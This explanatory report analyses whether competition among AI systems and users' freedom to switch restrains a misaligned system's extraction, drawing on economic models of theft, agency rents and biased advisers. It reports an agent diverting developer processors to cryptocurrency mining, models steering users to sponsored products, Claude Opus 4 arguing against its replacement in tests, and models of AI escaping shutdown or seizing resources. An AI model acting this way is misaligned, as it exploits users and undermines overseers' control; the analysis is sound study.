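# Whether people's ability to switch to rival AI systems limits what a misaligned system can take from them

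## Extraction, outside options and the question at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work for people and firms can also take things from them. A system might cost its users money through a slanted recommendation, or use computing capacity they have paid for to pursue its own goals. A far more powerful system might take most of what they produce. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same problem between rulers and subjects and between employers and workers. One of their standard ideas is that people who can leave are harder to exploit than people who can't. The question here is whether the prospect of losing users to a rival limits what an AI system with the wrong goals will take from them.

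### Extraction and misalignment

Extraction means what a system takes from people, openly or covertly, beyond what they would freely agree to pay for its services. A subscription fee that a customer knowingly accepts is a price rather than extraction. If the system then steers her towards a more expensive product so that its operator can collect a commission, the extra money she spends is extraction, as is anything the system seizes outright. Someone whose only alternative is hunger will agree to almost any terms, so her agreement isn't free and doesn't rule out extraction.

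A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people it serves or affects. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, similarly counts conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society at large as misalignment. These groups can want different things, so an assistant may do exactly what its developer intends and still work against its user.

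Misalignment is different from incompetence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has failed at its job, but it was pursuing the goal its designer intended. Describing an AI system's goals need not involve a claim about its inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and that meaning is sufficient for this report.

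Misalignment also comes in degrees, and theorists assume different ones. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes a system that gives human welfare no weight. Mohseni lets that weight vary from 0 to 1. A result that holds for a system with no regard for human welfare should reassure us more than one that requires the system to give it some weight.

### An assistant, an agent and a superhuman system

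The smallest version of the problem is an assistant that steers its user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how far such steering can shift people's choices. In them, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, barely more than chance. The figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot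 that showed the sponsored titles first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them, and fewer than one in four of those users reported any steering. Because the researchers told the models to persuade, the experiments show what an assistant can do to a user's choices but give no evidence that assistants have such aims of their own.

A firm faces a larger version of this problem when it gives real resources to an agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps using software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent called ROME, reports that the agent diverted some of its developers' processors to mining cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for it. The developers learned of this from firewall alerts, which they first took for an ordinary security problem. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over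 multiple runs, and the developers traced them to moments when the agent was using tools and running code. The goal did not come from an operator's instructions, so this case is closer to the worry about misaligned systems than the book experiment is. However, it concerns a single agent in training and can't show how common such behaviour is among agents in general.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models diversion of this kind in general terms. The agent in the model divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software the owner wanted. It values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. Failed work, such as an honest but unsuccessful attempt to fix a bug, doesn't count as diversion because the agent was still trying to do the job.

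The most extreme case is a superhuman system that can seize what it likes. No such system exists, and the argument for worrying about one is based on incentives. Carlsmith points out that power, including money, computing resources and the ability to avoid being shut down, helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to gather it. He doesn't think every misaligned system would do this. His counterexample is an electrical grid controller that, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. That could do a lot of harm, but the controller isn't trying to gain control of anything more.

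The available evidence depends on how capable the AI system is. Researchers can run experiments on assistants and record incidents with agents. For superhuman systems, they have only mathematical models and the history of powerful people, and a finding about shoppers and chatbots applies to such systems only by analogy.

### How an outside option caps what a system can take

Exit means moving one's work, data or business to another AI system, or giving up AI systems altogether. A person's outside option is what she would get from the best alternative to her current system, minus what she would lose by leaving. Economists call that loss a switching cost, and it includes time, data and attachment as well as money.

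Suppose a woman produces 100 in a year with an AI system, after subtracting the system's ordinary price. She could produce just as much with a rival system, but it would take 5 from her and switching would cost her another 15, so her outside option is to end the year with 80. If her current system takes 15, she keeps 85 and stays, but if it takes 25, she keeps 75 and would do better to switch. It can take at most 20 before she leaves.

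Now remove the rival, and suppose that nothing but bare subsistence, worth 10, awaits her if she leaves. The same system can take 90 from the same person doing the same work. In both cases the rule is:

maximum extraction = what she produces − her outside option

The system may take less than the maximum, but the rule explains why a rival can protect people who never use it. A user can stay with the system and still be protected, provided that she would switch if it took too much and that its behaviour responds to that prospect.

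Under this rule, the protection could fail even while rivals exist. In the example, the ceiling of 20 is what the rival takes (5) plus the cost of moving (15). If the rival took 45, her outside option would fall to 40 and the ceiling would rise to 60. Adding ten more rivals that also took 45 wouldn't help her.

She also has to know how much the system is taking. If it openly takes 10 and covertly takes another 25, she ends the year with 65, less than the 80 she could have had elsewhere. But if she attributes the missing 25 to a bad year, she'll think that she produced only 75 and that moving would have left her with 55, so she'll stay.

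Finally, the ceiling depends on the outside option she has now, which may be worse than what she had before the system came along. For example, she might once have earned 50 in a trade that no longer exists.

People who are treated badly can leave, or they can stay and try to improve matters by complaint, negotiation or protest. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The two can help or hinder each other. A supplier has more reason to listen to customers who could leave, but fewer customers bother to complain when leaving is easy. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach models this as a game in which leaders set policy to prevent damaging exit, and voice gives members a share of the surplus from preventing it. In the example above, that surplus is the difference of 20 between what the woman produces and what she could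 get elsewhere. The threat of exit secures her 80, and she would need some form of voice to get part of the remaining 20.

### How time enters

So far the woman could compare terms and leave before the system took too much. A system strong enough to seize her output doesn't have to offer terms. It can take all 100 this year, and she won't recover the loss by leaving afterwards. If she leaves, the system loses what it could have taken from her in later years, so exit can restrain it only if it values that later income enough.

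The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of income received next period. With an annual factor of 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 today and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. A patient agent has a factor near 1. For an agent with discount factor δ, taking 20 every year forever, starting now, is worth 20/(1 − δ) today.

Seizing 100 once and then losing her for good is worth 100. At a factor of 0.9, taking a steady 20 is worth 200, so the system gains more by restraint. At 0.5, the steady 20 is worth only 40, and the system gains more by taking everything at once. The two options are worth the same at 0.8.

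People who can't leave may still produce less. Suppose again that the woman has nowhere to go, and that the system takes 90 out of her 100. She has little reason to work as hard next year. Say that she produces only 40 from then on, of which the system can take 30 while leaving her the 10 she needs to live. If it had taken 50 a year instead, she would have kept producing 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the greedy course is worth 360 and the moderate one 500. At 0.5 the order reverses, with 120 for greed and 100 for moderation. The system has a reason to hold back even though she has no exit, but only if it is patient and only because her work is worth something to it. (She still loses 50 a year, so "restraint" here is a long way from fair treatment.)

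Both calculations assume that whatever does the taking also receives the later income, which isn't always true. When users abandon a chatbot, the company that runs it bears the loss, and the chatbot's behaviour changes only if the company changes it. An agent in training has no customers to lose. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month has little reason to protect next year's takings, however patient it might otherwise be. In such cases, exit can limit what the system takes only through the developer, who may retrain or withdraw a system that drives people away.

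### The competing answers

Thompson argues that exit restrains even systems too strong for any government to punish, because people can take their future production to a rival. Another argument is that having to compete for work limits what each weaker agent can gain at the expense of the people who hire it. Thompson also adopts a claim from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, that self-interest restrains even a monopolist, since it can take more over the years from productive people than from ruined ones. Mohseni answers that a system that neither cares about people nor needs anything from them loses nothing when they leave or stop work, so exit cannot restrain it. Competition could also make matters worse if several systems draw on the same people and each expects the others to take whatever it leaves behind.

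These positions can all be right about different systems. Which one describes the systems people will face depends partly on how long AI continues to need human workers and customers, and partly on facts that researchers can investigate now. One is whether the freedom to leave restrained human rulers and employers, who had strong reasons to stop people leaving. Another is whether rival AI systems undercut each other or tacitly collude, each taking more than it could under competition without any explicit agreement. In the example, a rival that undercuts takes 5 and one that colludes takes 45. It also matters how difficult or expensive it is to switch, and whether people notice covert extraction, which the woman who blamed a bad year did not. Even easy, well-informed switching would help people little if every available system took about the same amount.

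## The view that rival systems limit each other's taking

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives his indifferent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. He first published the model in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. He starts with a system that a government can punish, then removes the government's power to punish it and adds rival systems.

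### When a government can punish theft

The system can buy zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people can put up with the loss or spend resources taking the zinc back and punishing the system, perhaps with a fine, a cap on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. The system does best by stealing and getting away with it, less well by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. It will therefore steal unless it expects to be punished.

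Whether the system should expect punishment depends on how much punishing it would cost people. Suppose a theft does 30 worth of harm. If recovering the zinc and punishing the system would cost 10, people will do it. The system can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If recovery and punishment would cost 50, people are better off bearing the loss, so the system steals the zinc.

A system with no concern for anyone can thus still behave honestly. Thompson argues that waste sets back any goal, so a capable system looks for the least wasteful way to get what it needs, and a credible punishment makes honest purchase that way. He applies the same reasoning to fraud, blackmail and pollution. The reasoning no longer holds once the system can evade or undo anything a government does to it.

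### When people can move to a rival

A system that strong would take everything if it dealt with people only once. Thompson therefore assumes that it deals with them repeatedly and that other equally strong systems operate nearby. Each can take any amount from the people in its own area but nothing from its rivals. People can move part of their zinc production from one area to another.

In each period the system trades, steals all the zinc, or skims, which means taking some zinc without payment but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. People see what it has done and then decide whether to leave. Thompson assumes that they follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they stay as long as the system trades or skims but leave permanently after a single theft.

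The system's income in a period is:

- S if it steals everything,
- T if it skims,
- s in each period after people have fled, from whatever they left behind,
- E if it trades honestly.

Thompson assumes that S is the largest, followed by T, s and E. Since skimming pays better than trade and doesn't drive anyone away, the system never trades. It either skims forever or steals once and lives on s from then on. If its discount factor is δ, the two courses are worth:

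skimming forever = T/(1 − δ)

stealing once = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Setting the first to be at least as large as the second and multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, or:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

(T − s) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the system gains today by stealing instead of skimming. The left-hand side is what it loses later by stealing, the difference between T and s in every future period, discounted to the present. The system does not steal when the loss is at least as large as the gain.

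Suppose that stealing yields 100 once and skimming yields 40 per period. Skimming is then at least as good for the system as stealing only if its discount factor is at least 60/(100 − s), where s is the income it keeps per period after people leave.

| Income after people flee (s) | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 |

With s at 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 and stealing once is worth 190, so the system skims. With a discount factor of 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so it steals. In the earlier example, s was 0 because the woman took all her output with her when she left.

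When s is 40, the system can take 100 today and still collect 40 in every later period, the same as it would have collected by skimming. Because a discount factor is always below 1, the system won't hold back, however patient it is. People leaving restrains the system only by reducing its income, and many people may leave without reducing it much. If most of the zinc comes from a mine, which people can't take with them, thousands could leave the area while s stayed close to T.

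### Why the threat to leave is credible

A threat to leave forever would not deter theft if people would be better off staying afterward. In Thompson's model, people lose H in each period when the system steals everything and f in each period they spend under the rival. By the time they decide, they have already lost H for the current period. Staying means losing H again in every later period, while leaving means losing f, so they leave as long as f is smaller than H. Their patience doesn't affect this choice because the model includes no one-time loss from switching. If it did, they would have to weigh that loss against how much less they would lose in later periods.

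Thompson assumes that people lose less than f to skimming, so they don't leave over it. In effect, f is the upper limit on what the system can skim.

Thompson acknowledges that this reasoning has much in common with the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 article *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. Tiebout described residents who choose among towns based on their taxes and public services. He assumed that residents could move freely and knew what every town offered, so a town that gave poor value would lose them. In Thompson's version, people still move between systems, but the systems give them nothing in return for the zinc they skim. He calls the result a "market for theft".

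### What the model assumes about the rival

The economist Tyler Cowen, who drew attention to the paper in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), treated it as a contribution to a literature, not the final word. The model's treatment of the rival most needs further work, because only one system makes decisions and the rival is just the number f.

Thompson assumes that f is smaller than H. In a footnote, he suggests that a rival might take less because it has little use for zinc, is more benevolent or has a comparative advantage in stealing. Any of these could be true of a particular rival, but none follows from competition. Benevolence also fits poorly with a model designed to show that people can be safe from systems that don't care about them.

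Suppose instead that the rival is an exact copy of the local system. If people expect the rival only to skim, they will leave after a theft, and both systems will hold back if they are patient enough. But people might equally expect the rival to steal everything. Leaving would then gain them nothing, so they would stay, and each system could steal year after year without losing anyone. Both sets of expectations would prove correct once people held them, and nothing in the model determines which set they would hold. (People might also produce less after repeated thefts, but that gives the system a different reason for restraint, which Thompson treats separately in his model of a monopolist.)

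A further difficulty is that T, the amount skimmed, doesn't respond in the algebra to what the rival takes, although Thompson describes strong systems competing by offering to take less. Suppose it did respond, and that people lose exactly what the system gains. If people would lose a little over 40 under the rival, the local system can skim 40. If rivals undercut one another until that loss is just over 15, it can skim only 15. People are then much better off, provided the system still chooses to skim. However, a system that gains only 15 from skimming loses less by driving people away. With s at 10, the discount factor it needs to keep skimming rises from 0.67 to 85/90, or 0.94. Even if better terms elsewhere drew everyone away after a theft, so that s fell to 0, it would need 0.85.

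Undercutting therefore helps people who live under a very patient system, but it could push a less patient one from skimming into outright theft. Collusion would increase skimming but reduce the incentive to take everything. Thompson's condition implies both the benefit and the risk of competition, although he discusses only the benefit.

In the model, the system also cannot stop people from leaving. But a system strong enough to take all the zinc in its area might well be able to close the roads out, and it would have good reason to, since it could then steal without losing later income. The claim that exit restrains such a system therefore depends on assuming that it can seize anything people have but cannot stop them from moving.

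Even when restraint works as Thompson intends, the system keeps robbing people. In the numerical example, it takes 40 every period and gives nothing in return. Thompson acknowledges this and says people become worse off with each protection he removes. He claims only that they avoid catastrophe.

He concludes that unrestrained predation requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail at once. That overstates what the model shows about exit. An impatient system steals everything in the first period even though people are free to leave. Exit then protects them from further thefts, because they lose f in each later period instead of H. This benefits people only if the first theft leaves them alive and able to produce.

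### Whether an AI system would be patient

Restraint therefore depends on how patient AI systems are. Thompson expects a superintelligent one to be very patient, because a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. He thinks this would make it give later outcomes far more weight than a human would.

Carlsmith and others have suggested that systems concerned only with the short term would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson replies that, by the same reasoning, a powerful system of this kind would have more reason to seize whatever it could at once.

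A long life, however, does not determine how much a system values the additional future periods it has. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, trace discounting to several causes across biology, economics and machine learning. They consider the most important to be the risk of not being able to collect a reward later, because either the agent dies or the reward perishes. Having no natural lifespan removes only one source of that risk.

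Designers can also make a system impatient. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, designers choose a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. Tannira and Bettencourt note that they choose it mostly for computational convenience. Even a factor close to 1 can imply a short horizon, because it applies at every step. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. If each step lasts a minute, a reward a day away keeps less than a millionth. A system that could run forever might therefore care very little about next year, though this isn't certain, since it may learn goals that weigh time differently from the rewards used in training.

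Researchers have begun to test how language models value delayed rewards, with mixed results. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and various sums delayed by up to five years. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Of the models tested, larger ones fitted this curve better. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't respond to longer delays and larger payments in the consistent way that standard discounting predicts.

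Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that two small models from the Qwen family discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. The way the smaller model handled deadlines weakens this apparent support for Thompson. The researchers offered that model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the later sum about half the time. Among the 30 models they tested, only frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in at least 95% of such cases.

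Frontier models' better scores suggest that more capable systems will handle delays more sensibly, but they don't measure how much weight those systems give to the future. All these tests also involve hypothetical sums of money, for which a language model has no obvious use. A system pursuing its own goal might weigh time quite differently than its answers about investments suggest.

### What expected replacement does to restraint

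The most obvious reason an AI system might be unable to collect a reward later is that its developer replaces it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how to include this risk in the system's discount factor. If people shut the system down with probability p in each period, it has a 1 − p chance of being there to receive the next period's reward, so its effective discount factor is its original factor multiplied by 1 − p.

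A system with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 60% chance of still being in use a year from now has an effective factor of 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, restraint requires an effective factor of at least 0.67. At 0.59, skimming is worth about 99 to the system and stealing about 115, so it steals even though it cares almost as much about next year as about this one.

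Developers replace their models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the Opus and Sonnet models dated 2025 that had left service by December 2026 lasted roughly 12 to 14 months. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. But retirement isn't always complete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT in March 2026 but remained available to outside developers.

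The comparison between 0.59 and 0.67 also assumes that people take a year to leave. Suppose they can leave within a month, and that a theft yields only one month's output. The system's effective factor of 0.59 a year is about 0.957 a month, but the factor needed is still 0.67 because S, T and s have all shrunk in proportion, so the same short-lived system now holds back. If it can seize a full year's stored output at once, however, S stays at 100 while T and s shrink to their monthly values. The factor needed then rises to about 0.975 a month, which is above the system's 0.957, so it steals again. Being able to leave quickly therefore protects what people are about to earn much better than what they have already saved.

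Thompson could answer that a system too strong for any government to punish is also too strong for its developer to retire. Retirement schedules would then matter mainly for weaker systems, although a superhuman one might still expect a stronger rival to displace it. But if a system can prevent its own replacement, it gains more by doing so the more patient it is. In Saklakov's model, a system with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as 48.75 periods' worth of reward to escape human control if the risk of shutdown in each period were 1%, and about 96 if it were 40%. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 would never gain by trying. These figures overstate the incentive, since Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, but they show why there is still a case for short-sighted systems despite Thompson's warning. Although a patient system has more reason to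 leave people something to live on, it also has more reason to make sure they can never switch it off.

A better reply to the argument from replacement is that a system may care about what happens after its own retirement. A system that wants paperclips wants them to exist whether or not it is around to make them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) sets out the usual argument about shutdown, in which survival is only a means to such a goal. If a successor will pursue the same goal, zinc that people produce after the handover still serves it, so the present system has a reason not to drive those people away.

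It therefore matters whether the successor will share the system's goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that has an incentive not to create successors whose reward functions would make them act differently. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. This is consistent with concern about what happens after replacement, but Anthropic wasn't testing whether the model would take less from people to benefit a successor with the same values. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the learned numbers that define them, for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore return one day, though it takes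 nothing from people while in storage.

Even a modest chance that its successor will share its goal could be enough to make a system hold back again. If the system above thinks that chance is 20%, its effective factor becomes 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 0.673, just above the two-thirds it needs when s is 10. If it would keep an income of 25 after people fled, the chance would have to be about 52%. A developer who discovers a theft will probably try to train the next model to behave differently, so stealing could reduce the chance of a like-minded successor. A system that cares about its goal beyond its own retirement therefore has another reason to hold back, but only from thefts it expects people to notice.

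## The view that competition among imperfect agents protects the people who hire them

Thompson's strong systems can take whatever they like from the people around them. The AI agents that firms use today, by contrast, handle money, data and computing capacity only because someone has given them access. To gain anything at that person's expense, they have to appear to do the job, and the person can replace them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to get something done, but the agent's goals differ from hers and she can't fully observe its work.

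An agency rent is what an agent gains over its normal pay because others cannot fully see or replace what it does. Suppose a shop owner pays an agent the going rate to order her stock. The agent picks a supplier that overcharges her by 8 and passes 5 of that back to the agent as a commission. The agent's rent is 5 and the owner's loss is 8. She would lose nothing if she could see every quote, and would lose less if she knew of a rival agent that took a smaller commission.

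### Hanson's answer to Christiano

A 2019 dispute was about how large such rents could become. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go badly without a sudden seizure of power.

The first begins with goals that are easy to measure. Developers can train a system by trial and error to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because they can see whether it worked, but they can't train it the same way to help her decide whether to, since nobody can readily score the answer. Christiano expects systems to become very good at the measurable versions of what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. Companies would still raise their profits, but increasingly by manipulating their customers. People would get richer for a while and find it hard to say what had gone wrong.

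Christiano's other route to failure involves systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever scores well, and such a system would score well because performing well would gain it influence. At first it would make itself useful and look harmless. During a war or a serious cyberattack, however, so many automated systems might fail together that people could not recover. These systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating. In his story, then, competition restrains them only while they still need people to choose them.

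In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson took Christiano to mean that agency rents would grow so fast as AI improved that people would end up far worse off than before. Hanson replied that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents, and that rents more plausibly grow roughly in line with the value of the work. On his view, if agents do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much to their imperfections and still come out ahead.

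He also pointed out that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and that the rents in those models are typically modest. So the literature gives no reason to think that an agent becomes more dangerous merely by becoming smarter. Hanson's example was a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse, on average, if the available managers were more capable.

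Hanson listed conditions that make agency problems harder. For example, an agent's information and actions may be hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, results may show little about the agent's effort, or either side may be impatient. Two other conditions worsen the principal's alternatives to her current agent. The agent may be unique, which leaves her nobody to switch to, or agents may coordinate, so that the next one takes just as much.

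It isn't clear whether AI makes these conditions easier or harder to meet. Firms can copy software far more cheaply than they can train new workers, so capable agents should be plentiful. But copies of one model are likely to share its goals and faults, in which case an owner gains nothing by replacing one copy with another. Market prices can also discourage an agent from diverting resources, as in Pinter's model, but that effect doesn't depend on the owner being able to switch agents.

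### Whether modest rents are enough to protect people

Christiano later explained that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and he worried about what they might do with their wealth. On this view, people could keep gaining in absolute terms while their share of influence over the future shrank, and would become poorer only if a conflict followed.

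Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that people own wealth of 400 and produce 100 a year, and that both grow by 3% a year. AI systems start with nothing, collect 5% of output as rent each year, and reinvest all of it at a return of 5%. After 50 years people are more than four times as rich as they were, but the systems own about half of all wealth. The ability to switch to rival systems might well have kept rents down to 5% of output, but it would not have stopped the systems from accumulating wealth by reinvesting those rents.

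The systems would need some way to keep what they took. An agent whose owner shuts it down after each task can't save for 50 years unless it passes its gains to something that shares its goals. Still, Hanson's evidence about the size of rents doesn't settle the matter, because economists' models of agency don't cover what agents later do with their money.

His argument from perfect rationality also has a gap. The agents in these models reason flawlessly, but they choose from a short list of actions, such as working hard or shirking, and the principal knows the list. In practice, an owner who pays an agent to cut her electricity bill might not realise that it can switch off the fire alarms. A more intelligent agent is more likely to find an option she hasn't thought of, and models in which the principal knows every option leave out that danger. Economists have also written very few models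 in which the agent reasons better than the principal. The lack of a finding that clever agents are worse is therefore weak evidence that they aren't.

Hanson has answered that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained much of what goes wrong between employers and agents. This is a fair point about agents of roughly human ability, but it has less force for agents that can find options no employee would.

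Critics also objected that agency models normally assume a court will uphold the contract, which limits the harm an agent can do. Many political cases lack that limit. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had deposed him and become Richard III. This one case doesn't show that child rulers fare worse than adults, many of whom also lost their thrones to their own advisers. More recently, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) has warned that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all work poorly on AI agents, because people can't interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act so quickly and on such a large scale.

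One response is that people would soon stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. Leaving could then substitute for going to court, but only if people discover the breach and can still leave afterward. Hanson's case is strongest for agents that do routine work under effective laws and compete with other agents that don't share their goals. It applies much less to an agent that can make itself impossible to replace.

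### How opposite biases can offset each other

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) has a more precise result about AI systems that give advice. It shows that, under certain conditions, competition between badly biased advisers can serve a user almost as well as one perfectly aligned adviser, with no court or regulator involved.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models about treatment, each of them built or sponsored by a different drug company. Each company would like patients to get better, other things being equal, but would also like the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Suppose that there are two companies and that each values a prescription of its own drug by 0.2 more than the benefit to the patient. For a patient who would do slightly better on drug B, the values might be:

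| | Drug A prescribed | Drug B prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Value to company A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value to company B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Company A wants the wrong prescription. But the two companies' biases point in opposite directions and cancel out in the average of their values. That average is higher than the patient's benefit by the same 0.1 in both columns, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

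Collina and colleagues call the general condition approximate market alignment. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁(a, y) to Uₖ(a, y) be the values to the k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every possible set of facts:

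|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's goals to within an error of ε, ignoring a constant c that affects every option equally. In the example, both weights are ½, c is −0.1 and ε is 0. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. For two providers it is like the line between two points, and for three, the triangle between them. The user's goals must lie in or near that set, but they can be far from every individual provider's goals.

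### Why a rival would offer honest advice

In the version of the game with the fewest other assumptions, the user picks a single provider. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule that specifies how its model will respond to anything the user might say. A trained model with fixed weights is roughly such a rule. The user then works out how well she would do on average with each model and picks the best. Finally, a case comes up, she consults that model, and she acts.

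Company B gains or loses from her prescriptions even if she uses company A's model, so providers in this game compete for influence over her decisions. Thompson's systems instead compete for what people produce.

The result concerns Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs. Let V* be what the user would get on average from a perfectly aligned provider, and V what she gets in equilibrium. The theorem is that V is at least V* − 2ε. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

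1. Suppose V is less than V* − 2ε. Any provider could drop its present rule and offer the one a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user would then pick that provider, because V* is more than she gets now.
2. The outcome would be the same whichever provider made the change, since she would be following the same rule.
3. No provider has made the change, so none of them would gain from it. Each values the present outcome at least as much as the honest one.
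4. The same must then be true of any weighted average of their values, including the one that matches the user's goals to within ε.
5. That average is at least V* − c − ε under the honest rule and at most V − c + ε at present. So V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, which rearranges to V ≥ V* − 2ε. This contradicts the first step.

Suppose the doctor uses company A's model and it steers this patient to drug A. In the table, company B values that outcome at 0.5 and the right prescription at 0.8, so it gains by offering an honest model. B does this because it dislikes A's bias, and it needn't care about the doctor. When the biases offset exactly, any advice that is worse for the user than honest advice is also worse for at least one provider, and that provider has a reason to offer honest advice instead.

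Consulting advisers with opposite biases isn't enough on its own, as Collina and colleagues show with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability ⅔. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her score always equals the sum of the two lawyers' scores. Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway without further information. The defence lawyer reports every innocent client as innocent, but also half of the guilty ones. Half the clients he calls innocent are then guilty, and the judge acquits only because she resolves ties in the defendant's favour. If he mislabelled any more, she would convict. Her average score is 5/3, whereas full information would give her 2. Once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, he prefers to reveal everything,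 because that raises the share of cases in which a guilty person is convicted from one third to two thirds. The judge gains more when the lawyers respond to each other than when she combines what each would say in isolation.

### What the experiments tested

The theorem is only useful if real models' goals surround a user's goals in this way. Collina and colleagues tested this in several settings.

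For moral judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS collection. GPT-4.1-mini scored each scenario from 0 to 100 under a prompt describing an everyday person who relies on common sense, and the researchers used those scores to represent the user's values. They then had a related model rephrase the prompt 100 times and treated each rephrasing as a separate, slightly misaligned AI persona. They fitted the weights for combining the personas' scores on part of the data and measured errors on the rest. With all 100 personas available, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single persona.

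The second test used MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and compared 100 personas with the average ratings of real viewers. The error fell by 71% when the personas' weights had to add up to 1, and by about 75% when they only had to be non-negative. A plain average of the personas did worse than the best single one, so the improvement came from choosing the weights well. The user doesn't have to find those weights, because the theorem requires only that they exist.

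The researchers used OpinionQA for real opinions. It contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. They randomly chose 50 respondents from each survey panel they analysed. A non-negative combination of the models consistently matched an individual's answers better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

These findings support the idea that a group of models can surround a person's values when no single model is close to them, but they fall short of showing that the theorem applies. The theorem's ε is the largest error over all actions and facts that matter to the proof, while the experiments report an average of squared errors. A 52% fall in squared error means a typical error shrank by only about 31%. In the first ETHICS test, the personas were rewordings of the user's own prompt, so their errors were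 likely to scatter around the right answer. A further test gave similar results with personas based on six quite different outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst. But none of these personas had a commercial interest, and rival companies' models may make many of the same mistakes.

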